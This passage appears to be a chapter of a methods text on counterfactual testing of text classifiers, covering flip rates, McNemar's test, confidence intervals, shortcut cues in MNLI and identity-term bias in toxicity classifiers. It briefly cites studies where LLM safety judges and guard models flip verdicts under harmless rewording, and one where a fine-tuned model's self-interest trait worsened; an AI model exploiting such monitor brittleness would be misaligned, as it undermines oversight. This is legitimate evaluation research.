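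Comparing two rewrites is still sensible for a classifier, because the same language model produced both texts. The original is a useful check because it should have the same attribute value and correct label as the second rewrite. A large difference between their scores therefore suggests that rewriting changed something else the classifier responds to. Reber and colleagues found such a difference when they rewrote replies to change their sentiment and then rewrote them to change it back.

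The drawback is that both texts in the pair are now machine-written. If the language model corrects all spelling, the comparison no longer shows how the classifier handles an edit in a customer's own untidy message. RATE also doesn't check labels. It assumes that each rewrite changed the attribute, which Reber and colleagues verified by reading examples. Some texts don't have the attribute in the first place. When GPT-4o rewrote a neutral question about folding clothes to change its sentiment and then rewrote it back, it described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size".

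## Measuring failure from pairs of outputs

For each pair that passes these checks, the tester has two correct labels and two outputs. Several measures summarise the outputs over a whole set of pairs, and they can give very different impressions of the same classifier. Suppose a tester submits 1,000 label-preserving pairs to a classifier with two labels and gets these results:

| | Altered text right | Altered text wrong | Total |
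|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 870 | 60 | 930 |
| Original wrong | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Total | 890 | 110 | 1,000 |

Accuracy falls from 93% on the original texts to 89% on the altered ones. This four-point drop is a net figure, since 60 labels went from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. The two accuracies alone don't show how many labels changed. They would be the same if only 40 had changed, all from right to wrong, or if 180 had changed, 110 from right to wrong and 70 from wrong to right.

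### Flip rate

For $n$ pairs, the flip rate is

$$\text{FR} = \frac{\text{flip}(x_1, x_1') + \dots + \text{flip}(x_n, x_n')}{n},$$

where, as before, $\text{flip}$ is 1 if the classifier gives the two texts different labels and 0 otherwise. In the example, the flip rate is 80/1,000, or 8%. After a label-preserving edit, every flip means that at least one of the two labels is wrong, so a high flip rate is bad. After a label-changing edit, a correct classifier always flips, so a high flip rate is good. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use this formula for label-changing edits, call the result the *label flip score* and look for high values. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, use it for guard models whose input has gained some harmless documents, and look for low ones.

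As She and colleagues point out, the flip rate requires no correct labels and does not measure accuracy. In the example, the 50 pairs where the classifier gets both texts wrong all count as stable. A high flip rate on label-changing edits can mislead too, because a classifier with two labels flips whether it gets both texts right or both wrong. If the 1,000 pairs had been label-changing, with the same pattern of right and wrong answers, the flip rate would have been 92%, and in 50 of those 920 flips the classifier would have gotten both texts wrong.

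The direction of the flips is also informative. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested language models that read a log of an AI agent's actions and judge whether the agent complied with a written safety policy. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of the verdicts, depending on the model, and all but one of the 516 changes went from "unsafe" to "safe". A correct judge's verdicts would also change in that direction, but the right number of changes is unknown because some actions violate both policies.

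Testers also have to decide what to do with unusable outputs. In the same study, Gemini 3 Flash returned malformed answers to 153 of the reworded prompts. Its flip rate, corrected for random variation, was 7.6% excluding these answers and 26.6% counting them as flips.

### Negative flips and consistency

With correct labels, a tester can separate harmful flips from helpful ones. The term *negative flip* comes from work on software updates. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) compares an old and a new model on the same examples and counts those that only the old model got right. In a counterfactual test, the model stays the same and the text changes, so for label-preserving edits the negative flip rate is

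$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } f(x_i') \neq y_i'],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A *positive flip* goes from wrong to right. The example has a negative flip rate of 6% and a positive flip rate of 2%. With more than two labels, a classifier can also flip from one wrong label to another, so the two rates may add up to less than the flip rate.

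Studies divide negative flips by different totals. The 60 negative flips here are 6% of all pairs, 6.5% of the pairs where the classifier got the original right, and 75% of all flips. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) notes that the negative flip rate cannot exceed the error rate after the change, which makes it hard to compare accurate models with inaccurate ones. It therefore also reports negative flips as a share of those errors. Here, 60 of the 110 errors on the altered texts, or 55%, are new.

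The share of flips that are negative, meaning from a correct label to a wrong one, depends on which texts the tester chose. In the study by She and colleagues, 72% of input guards' flips were negative on unsafe queries but 33% were on safe ones, because the added documents pushed the guards towards "safe" in both cases.

*Consistency* is the share of pairs in which the classifier gets both texts right:

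$$\text{Consistency} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } f(x_i') = y_i'].$$

This measure works for both kinds of edit, and a classifier can't do well on it by always or never flipping its output. In the example, consistency is 87%. Consistency alone doesn't show whether the failures were on the originals or the altered texts, but comparing it with the two accuracies does. Original accuracy minus consistency is the share of pairs that went from right to wrong (93% − 87% = 6%), and altered accuracy minus consistency is the share that went from wrong to right (89% − 87% = 2%).

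The same subtraction works on published results. DistilBERT's consistency was 53.5% on the inference pairs that Bhattacharjee and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite. If the edits preserved the labels, subtracting this figure from DistilBERT's accuracy on the original pairs shows that its predictions went from right to wrong on about 33% of them, and subtracting it from the accuracy on the rewritten pairs shows that about 4% went from wrong to right.

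### The average shift in score

All these measures ignore changes in score that don't cross the threshold. If the classifier returns a score $s$, the tester can average the change over all pairs:

$$\bar{\Delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} [s(x_i') - s(x_i)].$$

A positive average shift means the edit tends to raise the score. But increases and decreases cancel out. If the edit raised 500 of the 1,000 scores by 0.1 and lowered the other 500 by 0.1, the average shift would be zero. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by averaging the absolute change, $|s(x_i') - s(x_i)|$, which would give 0.1 in this example. The absolute change doesn't show direction, so it makes sense to report both averages.

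Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, show that changing a name can have a small average effect on a classifier's scores but a much larger effect on individual comments. They replaced pronouns in online comments with the names of controversial public figures and recorded a toxicity classifier's scores. On Reddit comments, the average shift for each name ranged from almost −0.02 to just over 0.03. Within a single comment, however, the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring names averaged 0.107.

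A shift in score can be statistically clear and still change few decisions. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) asked a language model whether 4,472 short biographies described professors or nurses. Changing the gendered words from male to female reduced the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. This shift rarely changed an answer because the log-odds varied so widely between biographies (a standard deviation of about 15 to 20). Answers flipped only 0.7 percentage points more often than they did after a harmless paraphrase.

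### McNemar's test

Could the fall from 93% to 89% be luck? If the edits made no difference to accuracy, a flip would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the flips depart from an even split. With $b$ negative and $c$ positive flips, its statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(60-20)^2}{60+20} = 20.$$

A value above 3.84 is conventionally considered significant, because chance alone produces one that high only 5% of the time. Chance would produce a value of 20 or more about once in 100,000 tests. The formula excludes the 920 pairs that did not flip, since they don't show whether accuracy rose or fell.

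A classifier can be unstable even when McNemar's test gives a non-significant result. Suppose the edits had corrected all 70 errors on the originals and caused 70 new ones. Accuracy would still be 93% and McNemar's statistic would be 0, but 14% of the labels would have flipped.

The test also assumes that the labels are correct. Suppose 60 of the edits (6%) changed the correct label, a lower rate than some audits of altered texts have found. If these are the 60 pairs that the tester recorded as new errors, the classifier was right on all of them, and its accuracy on the altered texts would be 95%, better than on the originals. If the classifier instead kept its old label on all 60, it missed 60 real changes, and its accuracy on the altered texts would be 83%. If the tester keeps the old labels, McNemar's test gives 20 in both cases. Adding more pairs with the same share of wrong labels would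 make the result more statistically significant but no more accurate.

The reviewers should check the 80 pairs that flipped and a random sample of the pairs that did not. Checking only the flipped pairs would find the edits that made the classifier look worse than it is, but miss those that made it look better.

### Submitting the same text twice

Some classifiers give different labels to exactly the same text. The tester can measure this by submitting each original repeatedly and calculating how often two runs disagree. Subtracting this *repeat rate* from the flip rate gives the excess due to the edit:

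$$\text{excess flip rate} = \text{flip rate} - \text{repeat rate}.$$

If 3% of labels in the example changed on a repeat, the excess flip rate would be 5%.

The repeat rate is sometimes zero. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) had four small open models choose the better of two answers. On 100 test cases, repeating the input changed no verdicts, while swapping the order of the answers changed 19 to 47. Models that run on a supplier's servers are often less consistent, even at *temperature* zero, which is meant to remove randomness from the choice of words. At that setting, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured repeat rates of 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The likely causes are small rounding differences and the way servers process requests in batches. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), which fixed the exact version of each model, the rate ranged from 0.13% for one Claude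 model to 5–10% for another.

This control can reverse a ranking. When Weng and colleagues reworded their safety policy without changing its meaning, GPT-5.4-mini changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts, depending on the type of rewording. Without the control, it would have looked like the least stable of the four main models. But its repeat rate was 6.8%, so the excess was only 1.1%, too small to distinguish from chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a repeat rate of 0.7% and a clearer excess of 3.6%. Users still experience the random flips, so the repeat rate belongs in the results as a separate finding.

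Averaging several answers to the same question is a safer way to reduce this variation than lowering the temperature for the test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature unless the tester wants to study the model at that setting, because it changes the model's behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, averaging four answers per question halves the variance of the result compared with using one. Unlimited repeats could remove only two-thirds of the single-answer variance, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

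Repeating a text also doesn't show which part of an edit caused the flips. Yang and colleagues changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers changed. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, 14.1% changed. The difference is too small to show that the model is especially sensitive to gender. In a second experiment on triage decisions, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model produced more change than repeating the same prompt, but 12 of those 14 did not produce significantly more change than a paraphrase.

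The paraphrase should alter about as much text as the edit under study. Yang and colleagues found that the flip rate on one question rose from 6% to 14% as the share of the prompt's *tokens* (words or parts of words) altered by paraphrasing rose from 5% to 60%. They also warn that some paraphrases change the meaning, which raises the baseline and can hide a real effect. A paraphrase baseline only helps identify the cause of the flips. A classifier that flips on 14% of harmless rewordings has a serious problem whether or not it treats men and women alike.

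### Confidence intervals

The flip rate of 8% is an estimate, and another 1,000 pairs from the same source would give a slightly different figure. If the pairs are independent, the standard error of a rate $p$ is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.0086.$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, so here it runs from 6.3% to 9.7%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples.

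The tester should estimate the fall in accuracy from the change within each pair, scored as −1 for a negative flip, +1 for a positive flip and 0 otherwise. This gives an interval of 2.3 to 5.7 percentage points. Treating the originals and the altered texts as two unrelated samples would widen the interval to between 1.5 and 6.5 points, and the tester would need about twice as many pairs to regain the lost precision. Pairing helps because the two texts in a pair tend to be similarly easy or hard. Miller calls this reduction in variance "free", and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that combining pairing with averaging over repeated answers lets controlled experiments detect differences several times smaller.

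The formula for the standard error breaks down when there are no failures, because it gives an interval of zero width. Suppose a classifier passes all 300 pairs in a test. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be

$$(1 - 0.01)^{300} \approx 0.049,$$

or about one in twenty. A perfect result on 300 independent pairs therefore still allows a failure rate of about 1%. A handy approximation for the upper limit is $3/n$.

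Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends that whenever a test finds no change, the report state the smallest change the test could reliably detect. Kaplan's own test of whether language models comply with harmful requests had only 35 questions and could reliably detect only changes of at least 11 to 23 percentage points, so a finding of no change on such a test rules out only large changes.

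### Testing many groups at once

Testers usually want separate results for many groups or types of edit, and the more results they compute, the more likely it is that at least one will look alarming by chance. Suppose the 1,000 pairs mention 20 groups of people, with 50 pairs for each, and the classifier's true flip rate is 8% for every group. There is a 59% chance that at least one group will have a measured flip rate of 16% or more, twice the true rate.

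Kaplan demonstrated the problem by comparing 40 models with themselves. Each model answered the same questions twice, so the true difference was zero. Even so, 2 of the 40 confidence intervals excluded zero, as expected with a 5% false-alarm rate. With 20 independent tests at that rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 20 groups, a p-value must be at most $0.05/20 = 0.0025$ instead of 0.05, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. In their triage experiment, Yang and colleagues applied the correction to sets of 12 tests, and only 5 of 120 comparisons with a paraphrase remained significant. The correction also misses more real problems. *Holm's method* limits false alarms equally well and never detects fewer effects. It compares the smallest p-value with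 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

The tester can also use the first round to find the groups that look worst, then write new pairs for them. Kaplan did something similar after a preliminary run on a model fine-tuned on harmful medical advice. One trait, self-interest, had worsened by about 18 percentage points in the preliminary run, but by 12 with new questions. Some shrinkage is normal, because luck usually accounts for part of a result that stands out in a first round.

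### Several variants of one text

Some studies write many paraphrases of each text and count the texts for which at least one paraphrase flips. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, define their *label flip rate* this way. It is usually much higher than the flip rate per pair. If each paraphrase has a 5% chance of causing a flip and a text has 15 independent paraphrases, the chance of at least one flip is

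$$1 - 0.95^{15} \approx 0.54.$$

So 54% of the texts would show a flip, although only 5% of the pairs do. With 30 paraphrases per text, the share would be 79% for the same classifier. Two studies are therefore comparable on this measure only if they use the same number of paraphrases per text.

The 54% figure also depends on the paraphrases being independent, which they rarely are. If 5% of the texts flip under every paraphrase and the others never flip, the rate per pair and the share of texts with a flip are both 5%. If the same number of flips is spread over as many texts as possible, that share is 75%. The rate per pair better predicts the effect of a single rewording, but the share of texts with at least one flip matters more if someone can keep rewording a message until it gets through.

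Variants of one text tend to flip together because they share a topic and often start equally close to the threshold. Ten variants of one complaint therefore provide less information than ten different complaints. The usual standard error ignores this and comes out too small. Miller corrects it by adding the correlations within each group of related items:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i}(z_{i,c} - \bar{z})(z_{j,c} - \bar{z}).$$

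For a flip rate, $z_{i,c}$ is 1 if variant $i$ of original $c$ flips and 0 otherwise, and $\bar{z}$ is the flip rate. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times the usual one.

Suppose the 1,000 pairs came from only 100 originals with ten variants each, and the correlation between flips on variants of the same original was 0.5. The formula multiplies the variance by $1 + 9 \times 0.5 = 5.5$, so the 1,000 pairs give about as much information as 182 independent pairs. The interval for the flip rate widens from 6.3–9.7% to 4.1–11.9%. A similar correction would reduce McNemar's statistic from 20, a value that chance would produce once in 100,000 tests, to about 3.6, just below the 3.84 cut-off for significance.

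Kaplan and Weng and colleagues handle this with a *bootstrap*. A program draws originals at random, with replacement, keeps all the variants of each one it draws, and recalculates the result. After 10,000 repetitions, the spread of the results measures the uncertainty.

### How many pairs a test needs

The answer depends on the size of the failure the tester wants to find. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a test needs about $3/p$ independent pairs, where $p$ is the true failure rate:

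| True failure rate | Independent pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers apply separately to every group or type of edit. Covering 20 groups at the 1% level takes almost 6,000 pairs.

A single failure is not enough to measure a rate. Estimating a flip rate of about 8% to within one percentage point takes roughly 2,800 pairs. To detect a fall in accuracy of $\delta$ in 80% of tests, at the 5% significance level, Miller's sample-size formula becomes

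$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{q - \delta^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $q$ is the expected share of right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right changes. If $q$ is 8%, a fall of four points takes about 385 pairs, two points about 1,560 and one point about 6,270. Halving the detectable difference requires roughly four times as many pairs. The 1,000 pairs in the example were plenty for a fall of four points, but would often have missed a fall of two.

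Many standard language test sets are too small to reliably detect the effects that papers claim, according to earlier research cited in *evalci* (2026), which presents software for paired and clustered comparisons. A tester with a limited budget usually gains more from adding new originals than from adding more variants of existing ones.

### From constructed pairs to real messages

Testers often choose texts likely to cause trouble, so even a precise flip rate is not the error rate that customers will experience. Weng and colleagues, for example, made half of their main sample ambiguous to have enough ambiguous cases to study separately, although such cases made up only about 10% of the dataset.

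The effect on the overall rate can be large. Suppose the 1,000 pairs included 500 ambiguous originals, with 75 flips, and 500 clear ones, with 5 flips. The flip rates are 15% and 1%, and the overall rate is 8%. If only 10% of real messages are ambiguous, the same two rates give

$$0.1 \times 15\% + 0.9 \times 1\% = 2.4\%.$$

A tester can make this adjustment only with a sample of real messages that shows how common each type is.

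The adjusted figure is still a flip rate, so it doesn't measure how often the classifier is wrong on customers' messages. That error rate depends on how often customers use the wording that causes trouble. Suppose 2% of real messages resemble the altered texts, on which the classifier is wrong 11% of the time, and the rest resemble the originals, on which it is wrong 7% of the time. The overall error rate is then 7.08%, barely above 7%, but it is 11% for customers who always use the altered wording.

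## Reliance on cues that only correlate with the label

A flip rate measures how often a classifier fails on a kind of edit, but the tester must first choose which edits to try. The best way to choose is to ask what cues the classifier might be using in place of meaning. A classifier that relies on such cues may react to a word that should make no difference, or miss a word that reverses the correct label.

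### How a classifier learns a shortcut

MNLI, a standard dataset for natural language inference, consists of sentence pairs labeled entailment (the first sentence implies the second), contradiction or neutral. Crowd workers wrote the second sentence of each pair to fit a given label. A worker could contradict "The shop opens on Sundays" just by adding "never". Many workers did something like this, so words such as "never", "no" and "not" are more common in contradictions than in other pairs.

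Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, measured the association with an *odds ratio*. Scaled to 900 pairs, their figures mean that about 95 of 300 contradictions have a negation word in the second sentence, compared with about 84 of the 600 other pairs. The odds of a contradiction are therefore 95 to 84 with a negation word and 205 to 516 without one, which gives

$$\text{OR} = \frac{95/84}{205/516} \approx 2.85.$$

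The exact figure is 2.86, for a list of 21 negation words that includes "never". A value of 1 would mean no association.

Training adjusts a classifier's weights to reduce its average loss on these examples. Raising the contradiction score whenever "never" appears reduces that loss and is much easier to learn than how "never" changes a sentence's meaning. The shortcut fails on a pair like "The shop is closed every Sunday" and "The shop never opens on Sundays", where the first sentence implies the second. But such pairs are a minority in both the training data and a held-out test from the same workers. A negation word correctly predicts contradiction 53% of the time, compared with 33% for a random guess.

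### Why a correlation in the data is not enough

An odds ratio describes the dataset, and two classifiers trained on the same dataset can use different cues. One classifier may have learned to compare the meanings of the two sentences so well that the word "never" doesn't improve its predictions. A cue may also be too rare to influence training much.

The direct test of whether the classifier relies on the word "never" is to remove it from a pair without changing the correct label and see whether the score changes. The classifier's labels alone don't settle this. If it labels most pairs containing "never" as contradictions, that may be because most of them are. Even if it wrongly answers "contradiction" more often on neutral pairs that contain "never", the cause may be some other feature of those pairs, such as their length.

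### UNMASK: from a suspected cue to a test

Ravuru and Srivastava automated the whole search, from finding cues to testing a classifier's reliance on them. Their pipeline, UNMASK, has five steps before any retraining:

1. **Propose cues.** GPT-4o reads batches of 40 training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns that recur. It writes each one as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any text. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code against the description, and GPT-4o rewrites faulty rules.
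2. **Filter them.** A program runs the rules on 5,000 examples and tests each rule's association with each label, correcting for the number of tests. A rule must have an odds ratio of at least 1.5, then pass again on the 30% of examples set aside for this purpose. On MNLI, this and the removal of duplicates reduced 625 suggestions to the ten with the best scores for strength, precision and coverage.
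3. **Screen the classifier.** The program takes examples that contain the cue but have a different correct label, and counts how often the classifier gives the label associated with the cue. It compares this with the rate on examples without the cue.
4. **Remove the cue.** GPT-4o edits examples so that the rule returns false but the correct label stays the same. The code confirms the removal, and Qwen3-32B labels the edited text without seeing the expected label. Rejected edits go back to GPT-4o with feedback.
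5. **Test the shift in score.** For each original $x$ and edited text $x'$, the program computes

$$\Delta p = p(y_k \mid x') - p(y_k \mid x),$$

where $y_k$ is the label associated with the cue. The classifier counts as using the cue if its score for that label falls by more than three percentage points on average and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01.

Unlike in iFlip, a separate judge decides when the loop in the fourth step stops, so the classifier does not influence which pairs it is tested on.

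One edited pair is about temples in Nepal. The first sentence says that both Hindu and Buddhist temples may take the form of a pagoda. The original second sentence says that neither may, because "no one" knows the style. The edited second sentence says that the temples "cannot use the pagoda form" because the style "is unknown". The pair is still a contradiction, so a good classifier should predict that label about as confidently as before.

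The example also shows a weakness of rules written as word lists. The list includes "can't" but not "cannot", so the program recorded the negation as removed although the sentence is still negated. If a classifier responds to negation in general, edits like this will understate how much it relies on negation.

### What BERT and RoBERTa used

The researchers tested three random seeds each of BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with more thorough pretraining. BERT relied on nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa on six, and each model relied on the same cues with every seed. In the table, "first" and "second" refer to the sentences of a pair, and the score change is in percentage points.

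| Cue | Associated label | Odds ratio | Score change | Pairs | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | 106 | Yes | Yes |
| More than half of the words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | 188 | Yes | Yes |
| Shared words over 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | 141 | Yes | Yes |
| Second over 1.5 times as long as first | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | 93 | Yes | Yes |
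| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | 152 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation word in second | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | 421 | Yes | Yes |
| Words like "all" or "never" in both, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | 47 | Yes | No |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in first, "no" or "none" in second | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | 78 | Yes | No |
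| "And", "but" or "however" in first, "never" or "always" in second | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | 75 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in first, "never", "none" or "no" in second | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | 27 | No | No |

The cue with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, was the only one that neither model used by this standard. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude from this that a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee reliance. They are right, but this cue is poor evidence. Removing it lowered the score by 7.4 points, more than removing either of two cues that BERT did use. The test had only 27 pairs, and the researchers calculated that it had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. The three word-overlap cues are better evidence because they have some of the lowest odds ratios in the table but the largest effects.

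The researchers also describe RoBERTa as "immune" to three cues. The claim is convincing for the cue that combines "there" or "is" with "no", since removing it hardly changed RoBERTa's score. For the other two, the score fell slightly, and with 47 and 75 pairs the test could easily have missed a small effect.

### How far to trust the edits

A graduate-level reviewer read 100 of the accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label, including 45 of 50 edits to MNLI pairs and 49 of 50 edits to online comments. The five MNLI failures were borderline cases, such as softening "never" to "rarely".

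Even a few such cases can matter, because a fall of only three points counts as using the cue. Suppose 10% of the edits turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, and a good classifier's contradiction score fell by 50 points on each of them. This alone would lower the average by five points, and the test would wrongly indicate that the classifier relies on the cue.

Comparing the models gives some protection against this, because both classifiers received the same edited texts. If damaged labels had caused the fall in BERT's scores on the last cues in the table, RoBERTa's scores should have fallen too, since it is the more accurate model. The differences between BERT and RoBERTa are therefore more trustworthy than the size of any single effect.

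Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that an edit cannot change only the cue. If a text contains several cues, GPT-4o removes them together, so the change in score is an upper limit on how much any one of them contributed. The problem is worst for word overlap, because two sentences that share most of their words must be substantially rewritten to share only a few. The study also lacks the control that Yang and colleagues used, a paraphrase that alters a similar amount of text but leaves the cue in place. The originals came from MNLI's training data, on which a classifier tends to be unusually confident, so some loss of confidence after any rewording would be unsurprising.

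Finally, the pipeline detects only cues that can be written as a line of code, so it would miss a classifier's reliance on an ironic tone or a topic.

### Sentiment words as a check on the method

The researchers ran the same steps on two sets of film reviews, where they expected to find no shortcuts. The filters again returned ten cues for each dataset, with average odds ratios of about 5. All were words and phrases of praise or criticism, such as "excellent" and "stupid". Only five cues in one dataset and eight in the other appeared in enough reviews to test. The tests confirmed none of these 13, and removing them lowered BERT's score by less than one point on average.

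This makes sense because words like "excellent" express the sentiment the classifier is supposed to detect. To keep a review positive, GPT-4o has to replace "excellent" with other praise, which the classifier also recognises. The result is reassuring about the method because it shows that rewriting a text does not automatically lower the score, but it comes from one model and one seed.

BERT appears to use words such as "excellent" without depending on any one of them. Ravuru and Srivastava write that models "have learned to ignore" the correlations between such words and the label, but accuracy on IMDb reviews fell from 92.1% to 72.2% when they erased the internal features associated with these words.

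### Retraining, and the access each step needs

The confirmed cues can also guide retraining. The method that worked best on MNLI first trains a simple model that sees only the cues. It then trains the main classifier to learn what the simple model can't predict, giving more weight to examples where the cue and the label disagree. Guessing scores 50% on HANS, the test by McCoy and colleagues that includes the swapped doctor and lawyer. The method raised BERT's HANS score from 52.4% to 65.0% and reduced its ordinary accuracy by at most 1.2 points. RoBERTa's HANS score rose from 74.5% to 78.6%.

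BERT's improvement was unstable. On the HANS pairs that share all their words but are not entailments, its average accuracy rose from 9.5% to 55.5%, with a standard deviation of 18.5 points across three seeds.

A tester with black-box access can run some of these steps but not others:

| Step | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Propose cues | Training texts, without labels |
| Filter cues | Training texts with labels |
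| Screen the classifier | Labelled texts and the classifier's labels |
| Remove cues and test the shift | Texts that contain the cue, and the classifier's scores |
| Retrain | Training data and the ability to change the weights |

A company testing a rented classifier usually can't see the training data. It could run the first two steps on its own labelled messages, but these may contain different correlations from the ones the supplier's model learned. It could also start from cues that other studies have found in similar classifiers. Writing and checking the edits for all ten MNLI cues cost only about $7.

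### When the cue is the name of a group

Shortcuts are especially harmful when the cue is a word for a group of people. Abusive comments often mention the group they attack, so words like "gay" and "Muslim" appear more often in comments labelled toxic than in others. A classifier can learn to treat any mention of these groups as a sign of abuse. A platform that uses the classifier will then remove harmless posts by and about the people it is trying to protect.

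Garg and colleagues give a stark example. A toxicity classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. They turned this comparison into a general requirement. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be a list of words for groups, and let $\Phi_{\mathcal{A}}(x)$ be all the texts made by swapping a group word in $x$ for another on the list. A classifier $f$ satisfies *counterfactual token fairness* with tolerance $\epsilon$ if

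$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and all } x' \in \Phi_{\mathcal{A}}(x).$$

In practice, they report an average gap, which is the absolute change in score averaged over all the swaps for each text and then over all texts that contain a group word. If "straight" were the only alternative on the list, the gap for "Some people are gay" would be 0.96.

A classifier can be unfair even if swapping one group word for another doesn't change its score. As one remedy, Garg and colleagues tried replacing every group word with the same placeholder before classification, which guarantees that swaps can't change the score. But the score can still depend on other words that reveal the group. For example, "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple" still differ in the words "church" and "temple" after the group names are replaced.

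The requirement also differs from equal error rates across groups. A classifier could be equally accurate on real comments about two groups but fail when a tester swaps the groups' names, because people tend to discuss the groups in different contexts.

### When swapping names is not a fair test

Swapping one group name for another doesn't always preserve the correct label. Garg and colleagues contrast "That's so gay", which people often use as an insult, with "That's so straight", which they don't, so giving both the same score would be a mistake. Stereotypes cause the same problem, since a remark can be abusive about one group and meaningless about another.

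A test that replaces one group name with another can concentrate on comments that people have labelled non-toxic. A harmless comment seldom becomes abusive after the replacement, whereas a comment that is toxic only because of a stereotype often stops being toxic. The test then detects only false alarms, so it can't show whether the classifier overlooks abuse of some groups more than others.

Other swaps produce text that people rarely write. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* points out that people say "transgender athletes" but rarely "cisgender athletes" (athletes who are not transgender), because they usually say "athletes". Replacing "transgender" with "cisgender" therefore produces text that still brings up transgender issues, and a classifier that reacts to the topic may give both texts the same high score and pass the test.

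Swapping group terms causes further problems in languages with more complex grammar. Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, compiled 85 Dutch terms for social groups, because a translated English list would have included groups that rarely appear in Dutch hate speech and left out others, such as Moroccans. Some of the swaps gave adjectives the wrong ending, and another turned an instruction to speak Dutch into one to speak "Latina". They also tried accepting only swaps that a language model rated at least as probable as the original, but this let through a sentence about someone "coming out as young".

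Bauer and colleagues added the swapped sentences to the training data, and accuracy rose from 75% to between 77% and 79%. Imperfect sentences can evidently still be useful for training, but they are less suitable for testing, because the bad grammar might cause a change in score.

### What rewrites found that word lists missed

*Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* avoids such artificial swaps by having Google's LaMDA language model rewrite harmless online comments with instructions such as "make this not about Muslims". LaMDA could change several references consistently. In one comment, it replaced Muslim women with Jewish men and headscarves with yarmulkes. In another, it replaced an organisation of Jewish gun owners with the National Rifle Association. A word list would catch such indirect references only if someone had thought to include them.

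The researchers then submitted the comments to Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, and compared three ways of altering comments about Islam. The figures include only altered texts that human reviewers approved.

| Method | Texts approved | Average change in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Swap Islamic terms for Christian ones | 84.5% | −0.08 |
| Rewrite with a language model | 62.3% | −0.15 |
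| Delete the terms | 33.0% | −0.17 |

The swaps found only about half the effect that the rewrites did, probably because a swapped comment is still about religion. If Perspective gives higher scores to any mention of religion, replacing Islam with Christianity will hide most of the problem. Deleting the terms revealed at least as large an effect as the rewrites did, so the important step was removing the topic, which doesn't require a language model. But deletion worked on only a third of the comments, mostly easy ones, while the language model made this comparison possible for almost twice as many.

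For comments about gay and transgender people, however, the word-list swaps produced slightly larger changes than the rewrites, though the swap results rest on only 10 and 7 comments. A tester who has time for both methods should use both, because swapping one group for another tests something different from removing any mention of a group.

### Identity terms in newer classifiers

UNMASK found the same bias without a list of groups to look for. Ravuru and Srivastava ran it on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments with toxicity labels from crowd workers. Of the ten cues left after filtering, six contained words for groups, and together they covered six of the eight groups that the dataset tracks, all except men and women. Removing these cues lowered the toxicity score by 43 to 52 percentage points in BERT and 43 to 51 in RoBERTa. RoBERTa had been robust to some of the shortcuts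 in MNLI, but it was no more robust than BERT to these.

The size of the effect should be interpreted with some caution because the edits also removed other cues from the same comments. These included insults such as "idiot", whose removal lowered the score even more (by 67 points in BERT). Insults are also a doubtful example of a shortcut, since they are part of what makes a comment toxic. However, when the researchers removed one cue at a time, BERT still met the criterion for reliance on all six group cues.

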